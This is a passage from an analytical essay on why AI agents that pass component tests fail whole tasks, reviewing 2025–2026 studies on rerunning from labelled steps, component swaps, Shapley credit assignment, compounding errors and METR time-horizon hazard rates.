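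Low scores can be equally misleading. *Structural Baselines* also tested how well a small Mistral model could identify the decisive step in airline jobs where the agent had left something undone. The model's accuracy rose from 41 to 85 per cent when the researchers told it that the decisive step in such cases is the one where the agent gives up. Most of its apparent errors came from using a different definition of "decisive".

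Even perfect agreement would not show that the labelled mistake caused the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that someone who only reads a finished transcript cannot tell what caused a failure from what accompanied it. They note that the MAST researchers often found verification failures in successful runs too. Qi and colleagues counted 381 mistakes in a sample of 50 failed runs, or nearly eight per run, and agents later repaired 62 per cent of the mistakes that were not decisive. Anyone who uses labels as evidence for components has to assume that a single mistake caused the failure and that it belongs to a single component.

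### Rerunning from the labelled step

Researchers can test the first of these assumptions by going back and changing the step. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) had 13 models diagnose 62 failed runs in a simulated back office. For each run, a model chose one step and proposed a replacement action. Software restored the state just before that step, carried out the new action and let the original agent continue. It did this five times with the new action and five times with the agent's original action, as a placebo. If the agent succeeds in four of five runs with the new action and one of five with the old one, the diagnosis scores 80 − 20 = 60 points.

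Grok 4.7 had the best average score, 51 points, though the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. There were five failures that no model repaired. When Canale and Soulis forced a strong model to act at the last step, its score fell by 17 points, so this shortcut, which works on some labelled benchmarks, is less effective here.

A successful repair, such as the forced lookup before a payment, shows where a run could still be saved but not which capacity was missing. A run may also have several steps at which a repair would work. If the bookkeeping agent would otherwise pay the old balance at step 22, replacing the payment with a ledger lookup would probably save the run, and so would a lookup at step 20.

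The comparison is fair only if the software restores the earlier state fully. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on 24 saved states in an environment whose tools failed at random, using a fixed program instead of a language model. With a failure rate of 20 per cent, copies restored from the same save behaved differently from one another in 22 of the 24 states. When they started every copy with the same random-number sequence, the copies always behaved alike, but they still differed from the original run in 20 states because the save did not record how far through the sequence that run was. Once the researchers saved that position too, all the copies matched the original run.

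### Testing each component separately

*Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing the components of programming agents separately, as programmers test parts of ordinary software. Bean and colleagues give similar advice about benchmarks.

Kuang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Atomic to Agentic*, did this for mathematics. They drew up a list of skills from earlier research and advice from mathematicians, and wrote tests of three abilities:

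- Planning: choosing the skills a problem needs, writing a full plan, or choosing the next step of a half-finished solution.
- Action: using one skill at a time, such as calculating or translating a theorem into a formal language.
- Feedback: judging whether a solution is right, finding its first error or suggesting a repair.

They left out memory because they found it hard to test in a controlled way. The table compares some of the scores with the share of problems each model solved on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Newer models have since replaced those in the table.

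| Model | AIME 2025 | Next step | Full plan | Action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 41 | 85 | 89 | 54 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 34 | 66 | 81 | 48 |
| GLM-4.7 | 96% | 29 | 8 | 65 | 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 82% | 29 | 7 | 85 | 21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16% | 46 | 44 | 67 | 41 |

Kuang and colleagues conclude that models with similar final scores can have very different abilities, and suggest that training on final answers may weaken planning. The component scores do differ, but some are hard to accept as measures of planning. GLM-4.7 solved 96 per cent of the competition problems but scored 8 for its plans. Llama 4 Maverick was the best of these models at choosing the next step but solved 16 per cent of the problems. A model that solves nearly every problem must have some way of getting from one step to the next, even if it can't or doesn't write the steps down as the test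 requires.

The scoring may explain part of the mismatch. Kuang and colleagues compared each proposed step with the next step in a reference solution that an AI agent had produced, so a model could lose marks for a different step that works just as well. They also report that some models skipped to a final answer when told to give only the next step. This failure to follow instructions may have little to do with how the model plans when it can solve the problem its own way.

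The paper compares seven models' competition results with their component scores. The competition results correlate at about .73 with action, .06 with feedback and −.22 with planning (choosing the next step). Seven models are too few to show that planning doesn't matter, but the results don't support the idea that this planning test measures something the competition requires.

People use such scores to decide where to look for a fault, so the test's validity matters. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) suggests that when an agent has a high planning score but seldom finishes its tasks, the problem may lie in execution. That follows only if the test requires the same planning as the tasks. If the test is easier or measures a different kind of planning, an engineer may repair execution when the plans were at fault. Separate testing also relies on a component working the same way alone as it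 does in the middle of a long run.

### Putting a weaker model in charge of one component

One way to test a component while keeping it in the task is to swap the model that performs it. In *PSE*, Cao and Liu (2026) split each turn of an agent into three calls to a language model. In the first, which they call planning, the model decides whether to search for tools, execute one or finish, and writes any search query. In the second, it selects a tool from those found so far. In the third, execution, it writes the inputs for that tool. Cao and Liu first used Claude Opus 5.5 for all three calls, then replaced it with the weaker Claude Haiku 5.5 in one call at a time. Each version of the agent made one attempt at each of the same 600 simulated office tasks, which covered sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources.

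Giving Haiku the planning call lowered the success rate the most. The size of the drop is uncertain because the paper's table and text still disagreed in the version of 30 November 2026. The success rates below for selection and execution are calculated from the percentage declines in the text.

| What Haiku was in charge of | Success in the paper's table | Success in its text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | 29% |
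| Planning | 19% | 15% |
| Selection | 26% | 23% |
| Execution | 23% | 21% |
| Everything | 14% | 5% |

Using a weaker planner lowers the score by 14 percentage points in both versions. In the table, the gap between a weak planner and a weak executor is only 4 points, with a standard error of about 2.3 points if the two sets of runs are treated as independent, so the overall scores alone don't firmly establish which is worse. But the planning swap gave the lowest score in all six kinds of office work, which makes chance a less likely explanation. When Cao and Liu used Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the weaker model, the planning swap again caused the largest drop, from 33 to 28 per cent.

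The baseline is also unclear. Cao and Liu describe two agents that use Opus throughout, one split into three calls and one ordinary agent. They say they compared the swaps with the split agent, but their table has only one row for Opus. If that row shows the ordinary agent, some of each drop could come from splitting the agent. The three swaps could still be compared with each other, since all of them used the split agent.

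"Planning" here also means much less than choosing a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Suppose the bookkeeping agent has found both a lookup tool and a payment tool. In the planning call, the model only decides to execute something. In the selection call, it decides whether to reread the balance or pay, which most people would call planning. The model also decides whether to finish in the planning call, and if it stops too early, it will fail however well it chooses tools. Counting the runs that ended too early would show whether early stopping accounts for much of the drop.

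### Poor planning or missing knowledge?

Another of Cao and Liu's experiments suggests a different explanation for the weaker model's failures. They gave ordinary single-model agents a list of tools and workflow instructions for each kind of office work. According to the paper's table, Haiku's success rate rose from 14 to 38 per cent, above the 33 per cent Opus achieved without help, and Opus's rose to 55 per cent.

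The help didn't change Haiku's parameters, so any general planning ability it had stayed the same. It may have failed at first because it didn't know how these offices do things or which tools existed. For instance, a model that doesn't know a sales record needs a second update might finish too early, which would count as a planning failure in the swap experiment. Cao and Liu connect good tool planning with knowledge of the workflow, and recommend improving both.

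But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge. The agents no longer had to search for tools, so the help removed one of the three decisions that Cao and Liu call planning, and it also narrowed the choice of tools. A better test would give some agents only the tool list and others only the workflow instructions. Cao and Liu could also repeat the planning swap with both kinds of help in place. If Haiku no longer did much worse than Opus as the planner, missing knowledge or the need to search would explain the original drop better than a lack of planning ability.

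The help also fitted the test unusually well. Each tool list combined the tools named in the specifications of the same 100 tasks that the agents then had to do, and Opus wrote the instructions by condensing descriptions of the workflows. Cao and Liu say that no test labels leaked, but an agent starting a new kind of job wouldn't have a list made from its future tasks. Haiku would therefore probably score below 38 per cent with an ordinary company manual. Cao and Liu also write that both models improved with the help in all six kinds of work, but in their table Haiku falls from 9 to 4 per cent in human resources.

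An engineer who swaps one component assumes that the others will keep doing what they did before. In PSE, the software enforces the division between components, since the execution call can't choose a different tool. But all three calls read the same history, and a poor search leaves the selection call with worse tools to choose from. Swapping in a weaker planner therefore measures its effect on everything that follows, which helps predict end-to-end success but doesn't measure planning alone.

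### Dividing the credit between components

The losses from separate swaps don't usually add up to the loss from replacing everything. In PSE's table, the three swaps lowered performance by 14, 7 and 10 percentage points, or 31 in total, but using Haiku for everything lowered it by only 19. The losses overlap because a task that has already failed through poor planning can't fail again through poor selection. Calculating how much each component contributes therefore requires a rule for dividing the overlap.

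Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, provide such a rule. Suppose an agent has two components, planning and execution, and an engineer can use a weak or a strong model for each.

| Planning | Execution | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 10% |
| Strong | Weak | 20% |
| Weak | Strong | 30% |
| Strong | Strong | 70% |

If the engineer improves planning first, success rises by 10 points, and improving execution then adds 50. In the opposite order, execution adds 20 and planning adds 40. The Shapley value of a component is its average gain over all the orders, so planning gets (10 + 40) / 2 = 25 points and execution gets (50 + 20) / 2 = 35, which add up to the full gain of 60. The components interact, because improving both gains 30 points more than the sum of improving each alone. The Shapley values split that extra gain equally between them.

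With *n* components, the value of component *i* is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* + *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where *S* is a set of other components that already have the strong model, |*S*| is their number and *v* is the success rate. The sum covers every such set, including the empty one. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly those components come before *i*.

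*Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to agents with four components: planning, reasoning, action and reflection. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B in every component. For each of nine other models, all now superseded, they tested all 16 ways of assigning either Llama or the other model to each component. The table shows how they divided the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the components, in percentage points.

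| Component | Mathematics | Operating-system tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4 | 8 |
| Reasoning | 13 | 46 |
| Action | 44 | 7 |
| Reflection | 4 | −1 |

The same four components thus matter to very different degrees in the two kinds of task. The same name may also refer to different kinds of work. Yang and colleagues count applying theorems accurately as action, but another researcher could reasonably call it reasoning. The large value for action in mathematics therefore doesn't show that reasoning is unimportant there.

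The results for each combination show more than the averages. In algebra, giving Claude only the planning component lowered the success rate from 21.6 to 18.4 per cent. The rate was 63.2 per cent when Claude handled both planning and action, and 78.0 per cent when it also handled reasoning. A researcher who improved only planning would have seen no benefit, although better plans might help once another component can carry them out.

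Shapley values don't show this difference. In the two-component example, suppose strong planning alone gave 35 per cent success and strong execution alone 45 per cent, with the other two rates unchanged. The components would no longer interact, but their Shapley values would still be 25 and 35. Improving planning alone would raise the success rate by 25 points instead of 10. An engineer who can improve only one component needs the success rates of the combinations, not just the Shapley values.

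The values also depend on the model used for comparison. When Yang and colleagues replaced Llama 3 8B with GPT-3.5 as the default model in a robot task, 92 per cent of pairs of models kept the same order when ranked by reasoning, but only 58 per cent did when ranked by reflection. Chance would give about 50 per cent.

Yang and colleagues then compared the Shapley values with separate tests, in which another model scored single steps of planning, reasoning and action in algebra. These scores correlated with the corresponding Shapley values at .81, .77 and .67. This is convergent evidence, but discriminant evidence is missing, because they don't report whether a planning score predicts the value of planning any better than it predicts the value of action.

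Researchers can divide credit among steps in the same way. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tested this on artificial examples with known causes. In one example, two steps produced the outcome together, and the method gave them values of .44 and .45 and a third step almost nothing. With real agents, researchers have no known causes to check the results against. The method can also divide credit among any parts a researcher chooses, so it can't show that those were the right parts.

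### Supplying the correct output of a stage

The most direct way to find out whether a stage is holding an agent back is to do that stage for it. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, used work that scientists already divide into seven stages. The work analyzes videos from experiments in which scientists use light to alter the activity of nerve cells in flies and look for changes in how the flies walk. Software has to track the flies, put their paths into common coordinates, locate points on their bodies, compute features of their movement, identify walking and divide each leg's motion into steps. The final stage tests statistically whether the light changed how long the legs stay on the ground.

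AI agents had to write this software. None of their tracking programs passed, even when tracking was the agent's only task, and none of their complete pipelines produced a correct final result. Tracking seemed the likely cause because the other stages build on it. Horstmann and colleagues put correct tracking data into the finished pipelines and ran the later stages again. They also ran the final stage with correct outputs from every earlier stage. The table gives the final stage's average score, where 1 is a pass, and the number of passes in three runs. Claude Code used Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex used GPT-5.4.

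| Input to the final stage | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| From the agent's own pipeline | .47 (0 of 3) | .30 (0 of 3) |
| From the pipeline with correct tracking | .53 (0 of 3) | .33 (0 of 3) |
| Correct outputs from all earlier stages | .93 (2 of 3) | .83 (1 of 3) |
| Correct data, final stage as a separate task | 1.00 (3 of 3) | .73 (1 of 3) |

The final stage still failed when the tracking was correct, so tracking was not the only problem, though it may have been one of them. The programs for dividing leg motion into steps also failed in all six runs with correct tracking, and fixing one stage doesn't help much if a later one is also broken. To find out whether bad tracking alone would make the result wrong, the researchers would have to correct every other stage and leave the tracking as it was.

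Horstmann and colleagues attribute Codex's failures at the final stage to the earlier stages alone, and Claude Code's to both the earlier stages and its final program. The conclusion about Claude Code depends on one failed run out of three. Its final program may also have suited the faulty data the agent had when writing it. Supplying correct data afterwards tests the finished program, but doesn't show what the agent would have written with correct data from the start.

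This method assumes that each stage produces an output that someone can check and pass to the next stage. When Horstmann and colleagues gave agents only the raw data and the final question, the agents merged or simplified the middle stages, and only the first and last stages appeared in every run. If an agent has no separate stage for dividing leg motion into steps, there may be no point at which someone can give it the correct steps. The scientists' seven stages describe well what the job requires, but these agents did it differently.

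The same requirement makes the method easier to use for task components than for general faculties. An engineer can give the bookkeeping agent the correct balance just before it pays and check whether it pays the right amount. Working memory has no comparable output, so the engineer can only supply particular things the agent was supposed to remember, such as the balance, and each of those belongs to a particular task.

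## Why do agents that pass the component tests fail the whole task?

An agent can do well on a separate test of every component and still seldom finish the job, partly because small chances of error compound over many steps. If a job has fifty steps, the agent gets each one right 98 per cent of the time, and any mistake ruins the job, it will succeed in about 36 per cent of its attempts (0.98⁵⁰). This calculation assumes that mistakes at different steps are independent and that the agent never repairs one. Both assumptions are often false, so the true figure can be higher or lower.

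### What component scores leave open

Suppose an agent passes 80 per cent of tests on looking up invoices and 80 per cent of tests on posting credits, and a job needs both. It will complete 80 per cent of jobs if it fails at both components on the same jobs, but only 60 per cent if the failures never overlap, because each component then causes a different 20 per cent of jobs to fail. The range of possible completion rates widens as the number of components grows.

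| Component scores | Failures never coincide | Failures are independent | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at 80% | 60% | 64% | 80% |
| Ten at 95% | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| Fifty at 98% | 0% | 36% | 98% |

Multiplying an agent's component scores gives one estimate of how often it would pass both components together, but researchers sometimes present the product as a measured result. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models choose the least powerful procedure that can handle a request and, on a different set of requests, whether they keep to the tools a given procedure allows. Claude Opus 4.7 made exactly the right choice 54.8 per cent of the time on the first test and 26.1 per cent on the second. The paper reports an end-to-end success rate of 14.3 per cent for the model, which is the product of the two scores. It did not test both steps on the same request,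 and the scores are compatible with any joint rate from 0 to 26.1 per cent.

The exact rule uses conditional probabilities:

*P*(all steps succeed) = *P*(step 1) × *P*(step 2, given step 1) × *P*(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

Multiplying component scores to predict success on the whole task, as noncompensatory models do with abilities, uses each step's success rate from a separate test instead of its success rate once the earlier steps have succeeded. The two rates are equal only if the step is as easy in the middle of the task as it is alone.

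### The state each step leaves behind

A component test usually starts from a tidy situation, while a step in a long job starts from whatever the earlier steps left. The difference is clear in robots. In *ATOM-Bench*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies, the programs that turn camera images and instructions into movements, on 15 single-skill tasks with 100 human demonstrations of each. Each task required either a physical skill, such as pouring, or following one kind of instruction, such as choosing an object by colour. The policies then attempted new tasks that combined several of these skills. The table shows the results of the best policy, Pi0.5, on a one-armed robot.

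| Tasks | Average partial credit | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| Single physical skills | 56.2% | 46.2% |
| Single instruction skills | 95.7% | 94.3% |
| The single skills that the combined tasks needed | 83.3% | – |
| Combined tasks | 30.4% | 15.8% |

When unfinished attempts earn partial credit, the average score falls from 83.3 per cent on single-skill tests to 30.4 per cent on whole tasks. The 15.8 per cent figure for whole tasks gives no partial credit, so it is not comparable with the 83.3 per cent. Compounding accounts for some of the fall. If a robot has to reach a series of score points in order, has an 83.3 per cent chance at each, and stops at the first miss, its average credit falls to about 30 per cent only when there are about 15 points. Wu and colleagues describe just a small set of points per task, so something else probably went wrong too. They estimate that 73.7 per cent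 of the shortfall comes from combining skills. This is probably too high, because their formula takes the average single-skill score as the expected result and so counts ordinary compounding as a failure to combine skills.

Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, studied how the state left by one skill affects the next. In a household simulator, an agent chose skills such as "move to" and "pick up", and trained robot policies carried them out. When each skill started from a clean saved state, the policies succeeded in 90 of 104 trials. When each skill started from the state the previous one had left, the robot completed an average of 19.5 per cent of the plan over 30 runs and almost never finished a task.

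Compounding doesn't explain all of this gap either. A robot that succeeded at 87 per cent of steps and stopped at its first failure would complete about 44 per cent of a 12-step plan on average. On the three household tasks with 12 steps, the robot completed 22, 8 and 0 per cent, even though it could retry. The recordings suggest this was because a robot could count as having moved to a can once the can was in view, while still being too far away to grasp it, and because opening a door could push the next object out of sight.

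These samples are small, and the researchers scored the separate skills differently from the plans. They also couldn't reset the robot to a clean state halfway through a task, which would have been the most direct test, much like supplying correct inputs to the final stage of the neuroscience pipeline.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, ran a test close to this one on a language model. The task was a chain of calculations in which each step multiplied the previous result by a number from one list and added a number from another. Qwen3-8B, a small open model that reasons before answering, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there. When the same problems continued to step 48, it got the first 24 steps right in only 573 of 800. In a further experiment, Zhao traced most of this effect to the longer lists, which added only 144 tokens to the input.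 Zhao also gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value, and its error rate returned to about the level of a short task. The restart both shortened the lists and removed the model's earlier reasoning, so it isn't clear which change helped.

Business agents pass on faulty results in a similar way. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) links smaller pieces of work into 1,050 jobs across seven simulated businesses. A job's size is the number of tokens in the tool calls and replies of a successful solution, and ranges from 64,000 to about a million. In the social-media business, agents ran scripts correctly and submitted exactly what the scripts produced, but the next operation sometimes rejected the output, for instance because an audience had since reached its limit. A test of whether the agent can run the script would count these cases as passes. The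 rejection rate rose from 3.4 per cent in the smallest jobs to 16.5 per cent in the largest.

### Errors that lead to more errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how long models can keep executing a task when they are given the plan and the knowledge it requires. Each model had the necessary knowledge in a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. It also didn't have to plan, because on every turn it was given the word whose number it had to look up and add to a running total.

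All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of reaching the 15th turn without a mistake. If a model has a constant accuracy *p* per step, the number of steps it can complete with probability *s* is

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps. An even chance of completing only 15 steps implies an accuracy of about 95.5 per cent per step, well below what the first turn suggested. Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on. Earlier mistakes didn't automatically make later turns wrong, because Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

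The decline might have come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers to make a chosen share of them wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Small models still did worse than at the start when the history had no errors, so length contributed to their decline. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect with an error-free history, but they too did worse as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Gemma showed a similar tendency in the n-back task, where a history of 1-back answers made it more likely to give another 1-back answer.

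Reasoning before each answer removed the self-conditioning effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Training may have made them less likely to continue a pattern, or they may have worked out each answer from scratch, since their written reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers. Deleting old turns also helped the models that didn't reason, but telling them to check their work helped only partly. Because most leading agents now reason at length, self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem for them than for the models in this experiment.

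Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in one turn. Without it, even the largest models Sinha and colleagues tried couldn't reliably do more than six. The next table shows how many steps some reasoning models, all now superseded, could complete with at least 80 per cent success. It also shows the accuracy per step this implies if every step is equally hard and errors are independent.

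| Model | Steps | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

All four models would probably get full marks on a test of 100 single steps, although GPT-5 could complete 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Component tests with a few hundred questions are too imprecise to predict success on jobs of this length, even when they measure the right thing.

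### Noticing and repairing mistakes

An agent that can correct its own mistakes is more likely to complete the whole task. If the agent in the opening example corrected half of its mistakes, its chance of completing all fifty steps would rise from 36 to about 61 per cent, and if it corrected four in five, to 82 per cent. A test that scores one step at a time does not measure this ability, because the agent cannot return to a step to correct it.

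Agents repair many of their own mistakes. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,259 runs by agents using websites and desktop programs. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 46 per cent of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 66 per cent. Half of the repairs on these tasks took at most two steps. On a set of web tasks, an agent using GPT-5 repaired only 33 per cent of its errors.

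The agent succeeded in 60 per cent of the runs in which it repaired every error, 18 per cent of those in which it repaired only some, and 21 per cent of those in which it repaired none. These figures don't show how much the repairs helped, because easier tasks may produce fewer errors and ones that are simpler to fix. But about a fifth of the runs with no repairs still succeeded, so the assumption behind the usual multiplication, that every error is fatal, is wrong.

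Agents are also less likely to recover from a mistake in larger jobs. In SkillHorizon, agents that failed a check on a goal went on to meet that goal within seven further checks 88 per cent of the time in the smallest jobs and 73 per cent in the largest. An agent may never notice its mistake at all. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a collection of 1,794 runs by coding agents in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms much later. A bookkeeping agent that posts a credit to the wrong supplier might notice nothing until it reconciles the accounts at the end of the month, by which time it may have paid several wrong amounts.

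### Time horizons and the half-life of an agent

The largest body of data on agents and long tasks comes from METR. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that the agent is predicted to complete half the time. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

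Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that the results fit a constant hazard, meaning a fixed risk of failure for each minute that a person would need. An agent's horizon for 50 per cent success is then its half-life. If it has a 50 per cent chance of completing one day's work, it has a 25 per cent chance of completing two days' work. The horizon for 80 per cent success should be ln .8 / ln .5, or about a third, of the horizon for 50 per cent. METR had estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons at 15 minutes for 80 per cent success and 59 minutes for 50 per cent, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them means failing the whole task, and that agents recover poorly from errors.

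In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. A more flexible formula for the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *k* sets how the risk changes. The risk is constant if *k* is 1, falls during the task if *k* is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. New fits to METR's data put *k* clearly below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6, and at about 0.37 for people. For an agent with a horizon of one hour, the change from 1 to 0.6 makes a large difference.

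| Length of task | Constant risk (*k* = 1) | Falling risk (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% |

The data don't show that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose the risk of failure is constant within every task, but an agent has a half-life of four hours on half of the tasks and 15 minutes on the other half. It will complete 45 per cent of one-hour tasks. If the overall risk were constant too, it would complete 20 per cent of two-hour tasks, but it completes 36 per cent because the easy ones raise its average. Averages can also hide changes that do occur, as when a smooth average hid sudden changes in Newell's individual learners.

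METR's tasks differ in how often an agent fails them, even when they take people similar amounts of time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Ord had mentioned the possibility of such differences between tasks in a footnote to the original paper. Zhao proved that any curve of the kind METR fits is compatible with a risk of failure that rises within each task, and that many of these curves are also compatible with a constant or falling risk.

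Repeated runs can help show whether the risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk is constant, attempting a one-hour task twice exposes the agent to as much risk as attempting a two-hour task of the same difficulty once. The share of one-hour tasks it completes on both attempts should then equal the share of two-hour tasks it completes on a single attempt. The first share should be lower if the risk falls during a task and higher if it rises. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling risk. The main analysis indicated a rising risk for nine of ten leading models in the newer data, but when limited to tasks on which METR had timed people, it indicated a rising risk for none of them.

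This method assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a whole one-hour task, but Zhao's experiment with the lists shows that similar assumptions can fail. We therefore don't yet know whether an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. Evaluators could investigate this by recording at fixed points whether each run is still correct.

The newest agents are hard to place on the scale. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When it enlarged the collection in January, it acknowledged that relatively few of the tasks were too hard for the latest models (METR, 2026).

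### When the parts predict the whole

In 1962, Herbert Simon described nearly decomposable systems, in which the interactions within each part are much stronger than those between parts. This property makes a complex system easier to understand from its parts. Simon's example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Temperature differences between cubicles in the same room soon disappear, while those between rooms last much longer. For the next few minutes, one can predict a cubicle's temperature from its own room alone. Over a longer time, the other rooms matter too, but only through their average temperatures.

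If one step of an agent's job affects later steps only through a small, known result, such as a correct balance, then a test of a later step that starts from that result reproduces everything relevant about the earlier ones. The component's test score is then also its success rate in the full job when the earlier steps have succeeded. An engineer can check this condition by running the same payment step after many different successful openings to the job. If the success rate varies with the opening, or is lower than in the separate test, the earlier steps are affecting the payment step through something besides the balance.

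A task may be nearly decomposable even if the agent doing it doesn't keep the parts separate. In the ledger, one supplier's balance has no effect on another's. But an agent that handles forty suppliers in one run has all their balances in the same text, where old values can interfere with new ones and a mistake about one supplier can make a mistake about the next more likely. A test with one supplier may therefore be a poor guide to a run with forty. METR doesn't count jobs that split this easily as long tasks, and treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

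Simon also used an example of two watchmakers to explain why stable intermediate results matter. Each builds watches from 1,000 parts, with a 1 per cent chance of an interruption whenever they add a part. An interruption makes the unfinished assembly fall apart. The first watchmaker builds each watch in one go and finishes about 44 attempts in a million. The second makes stable units of about ten pieces and then combines them. This watchmaker completes about 90 per cent of attempts at each unit and loses very little work when interrupted. An agent gets a similar benefit from saving results that it has checked, provided the check works.

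### Whole jobs with 2026 models

SkillHorizon gives some idea of the size of the gap for models available in autumn 2026. It measures the share of a job's local goals an agent has met by the end and whether the whole job meets every requirement.

| Model | Local goals, smallest jobs | Whole jobs, smallest | Local goals, largest jobs | Whole jobs, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 96% | 90% | 73% | 52% |
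| Qwen3.8-Flash | 94% | 83% | 49% | 23% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 89% | 75% | 56% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92% | 79% | 21% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 51% | 34% | 2% |

Grok 4.6 showed only a small gap between its success on local goals and on whole jobs when the jobs were smallest. If its failures had been independent, even three goals per job would have lowered its whole-job success rate to 87 per cent, so the failures probably clustered in a few runs. On the largest finance jobs, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol met 86 per cent of local goals but completed none of the jobs. A high local score is therefore compatible with nearly any whole-job success rate.

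The agent had to reach these local goals during the job, so they are not component tests. It could miss a goal without attempting it, and often did. In 54 per cent of the failed runs on the largest jobs where the agent submitted a final answer, it had met less than a quarter of the goals and used less than half of its allowed tool calls. On the smallest jobs, the figure was 2.4 per cent. Few component tests would detect a tendency to stop early, because they usually end before it can appear.

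Robots are further from completing tasks reliably. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports a system that succeeded at least once in ten trials on 88 household tasks, but in all ten on only 11.

### Would a longer list of components close the gap?

Someone who favours explaining performance by components can reply that the lists of components were incomplete because they left out checking results, preparing for the next step and deciding whether the job is finished. If these were added, the component tests might predict performance on the whole task.

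The best evidence for this reply comes from the Tower of Hanoi. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that broke the puzzle into minimal steps, had language models vote on every step, and discarded suspicious answers. It made more than a million steps without a mistake. If each answer has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and errors are independent, a majority of nine is wrong only about once in 80 million steps. Voting doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake every time, so the system also looked for signs of shared errors. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting only slightly increased the number of additions a model could do in one turn, so it may be essential to vote on every small step. The puzzle suits this method because each step requires only the current position and the rule for the next move, but few office jobs can be divided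 this way.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agents and concluded that competence at sub-skills doesn't reliably add up to success on the whole task. In one example, a test of travel planning, GPT-4 often satisfied individual constraints but met all of them in only 0.6 per cent of its plans. Stronger reasoning models reached about 10 per cent, and the best system that added external checking programs reached about 65 per cent.

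Adding a check on the handover between skills helped the household robots less. When Rui and colleagues required the robot to be within arm's reach of an object before it moved on, it succeeded at the radio task and made 25 more attempts to reposition itself, but poor control of its movements was still the main cause of failure. *HeLM* (2026) reported better results with a robot that kept written notes of what it had done. When given new combinations of familiar subtasks, the robot completed an average of 78 per cent of the subtasks, though this figure again measures success on parts of the task rather than the whole.

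Training experiments suggest that models have to learn to combine skills. In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026), a model trained only on short tasks solved 93 per cent of short tasks but less than 1 per cent of medium ones, given eight attempts at each. Replacing a twentieth of the training data with medium tasks raised its success rate on medium tasks to 52 per cent. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on single skills hardly improved performance on chains of skills, whereas training on chains improved both.

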